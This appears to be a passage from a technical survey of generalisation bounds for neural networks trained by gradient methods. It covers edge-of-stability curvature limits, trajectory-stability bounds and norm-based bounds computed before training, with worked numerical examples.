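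If batch sharpness equals 2/α, at least one mini-batch must have a curvature of 2/α or more, so β must be at least 2/α. Using the lower full-batch curvature instead would make the bound smaller but invalid. We can't tell from oscillations in the loss whether SGD has reached this regime, because *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) notes that they can have other causes.

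The 1/t schedule in the MNIST example stays below the edge of stability. With c = 0.001, the threshold 2/αₜ is 2,000 at the first step and 200,000 at step 100, while the largest measured curvature is 1,692. Ordinary training with larger, nearly constant steps may behave differently.

### Using the edge of stability as a constraint

Curvature near 2/α makes the twin-run bound useless, but an upper limit of 2/α on curvature can restrict which functions a network represents. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) uses this restriction to bound the generalisation gap for two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss and full-batch training. The analysis covers every parameter vector at which the training loss has top curvature at most 2/α.

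Suppose hidden unit k has input weights wₖ and output weight vₖ, and inputs have norm at most R. The curvature limit implies

Σₖ |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖·gₖ ≤ 1/α − ½ + (R + 1)√(2F)

where F is the training loss. The factor gₖ depends on the data and is large for units whose activation boundary cuts through the middle of the data. For α = 0.4 and zero training loss, the weighted sum is at most 2. But gₖ is tiny for a unit that responds to only one or two examples, so such a unit can have large weights and memorise those examples.

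The bound holds simultaneously for all parameter vectors that satisfy the condition. We can therefore measure the curvature at the trained model and apply the bound there without following a twin run. This avoids the main problem with inserting a measured β into Theorem 3.12.

The bound depends strongly on the shape of the data. If the inputs lie in a mixture of J balls of dimension m, the main term shrinks like n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. For data on lines, m = 1 and the rate is n^(−1/6), which is 0.16 for 50,000 examples. The bound also includes other constants and a factor of J^(4/m), which is 160,000 for 20 lines, so it is more informative about rates than about the gap of a particular network.

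Low curvature alone can't guarantee generalisation. For distinct inputs on the unit sphere, Liang and colleagues construct a network that fits any labels between −1 and 1 with a top curvature of at most 1 + 3/n. This network satisfies the edge condition for almost any step size up to 2, even if the labels are random.

Their experiments show the same contrast. They trained networks on noisy labels with 50-dimensional inputs, either on a sphere or on 20 lines. The mean squared error against the noiseless labels was 1.02 on the sphere, about the noise variance, and 0.07 on the lines. In another experiment, a network trained on 30,000 examples quickly fitted the noise when the inputs were Gaussian, but resisted fitting it for tens of thousands of steps when the inputs were MNIST images. Extending the theory to deep networks remains difficult.

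A related bound covers training that keeps moving chaotically instead of settling at a point. Tuci, Korkmaz and Şimşekli (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, measure the complexity of the set of parameters that this kind of training moves toward. Their "sharpness dimension" depends on the full Hessian spectrum, so finding the top eigenvalue by power iteration isn't enough to compute it.

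### Comparing whole trajectories

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Free Topological Generalization Bounds via Stability*, compare sets of parameters instead of two final models. A trajectory is the set of parameter vectors that training visits, usually after it has come near a minimum. Training is trajectory-stable with parameter s if, for every choice of a point on one trajectory, the other has a matching point such that the expected difference in loss is at most s times the number of examples in which the two datasets differ. The matching points may come from different steps, so one run can lag behind the other without counting as unstable.

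Their bound also measures how spread out the trajectory is. Connect all its points by the network of straight lines with the smallest total length, and call that length ℓ. For a loss between 0 and M, the expected value of the largest gap anywhere on the trajectory is at most

s^(1/3) · (2 + 2M + 2M · E√(2 ln(1 + 4L√n·ℓ/M)))

With L = M = ℓ = 1, n = 50,000 and s = 1/n, the bound is 0.31. L appears inside a logarithm, so making it a thousand times larger with s fixed raises the bound only to 0.39. Because of the cube root, however, the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/3) even when s shrinks like 1/n.

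Proving that s is small is the hard part. The paper's general lemma bounds s by L times the sum of the average twin-run distances over all steps. For smooth convex losses with a constant step size, this sum can grow like T²/n, which is of order n after one pass. The paper also proves that s is of order 1/n for projected SGD on a nonconvex problem, but that proof again requires the usual assumptions about the loss.

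Tuci and colleagues therefore estimated s directly for a vision transformer, an attention-based image classifier, on CIFAR-100. They replaced 50 training examples and retrained with the Adam optimiser and a step size of 10⁻⁶. They matched each point on the first trajectory to the point on the second with the most similar losses, and recorded the largest mismatch. This mismatch fell as the training set grew from 100 to 10,000 examples, and was smaller when training started from a converged model.

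The results suggest that trajectory stability is plausible in practice, but they don't give a guaranteed s. The test compared losses on at most 500 examples, and the 50 replacements made up half of the smallest training set but only 0.5% of the largest. The authors say s is still challenging to quantify in general.

### Constants computed before training

Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, bound the weight norms from the initialisation, step sizes and weight decay, which requires no measurements during training. They then use those norms to limit how fast the loss changes with the inputs and labels, so the bound needs no β for the weights.

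The 1/√n rate applies only when the n evaluation examples are independent of training, so it describes the sampling error of a test set. For the training examples themselves, the rate is n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the input and output dimensions. With 100 inputs and one output, halving this bound requires 2¹⁰¹ times as much data.

The simulations use 100 inputs and cover only the independent case. When the output layer stays fixed, the formula gives a bound of about 0.40 for 5,000 examples, roughly 100 times the error implied by the paper's fitted line. When training updates both layers, the constant grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 1,000 hidden units and a weight decay of 0.1, the bound is about 13,000 after 300 steps of size 0.01.
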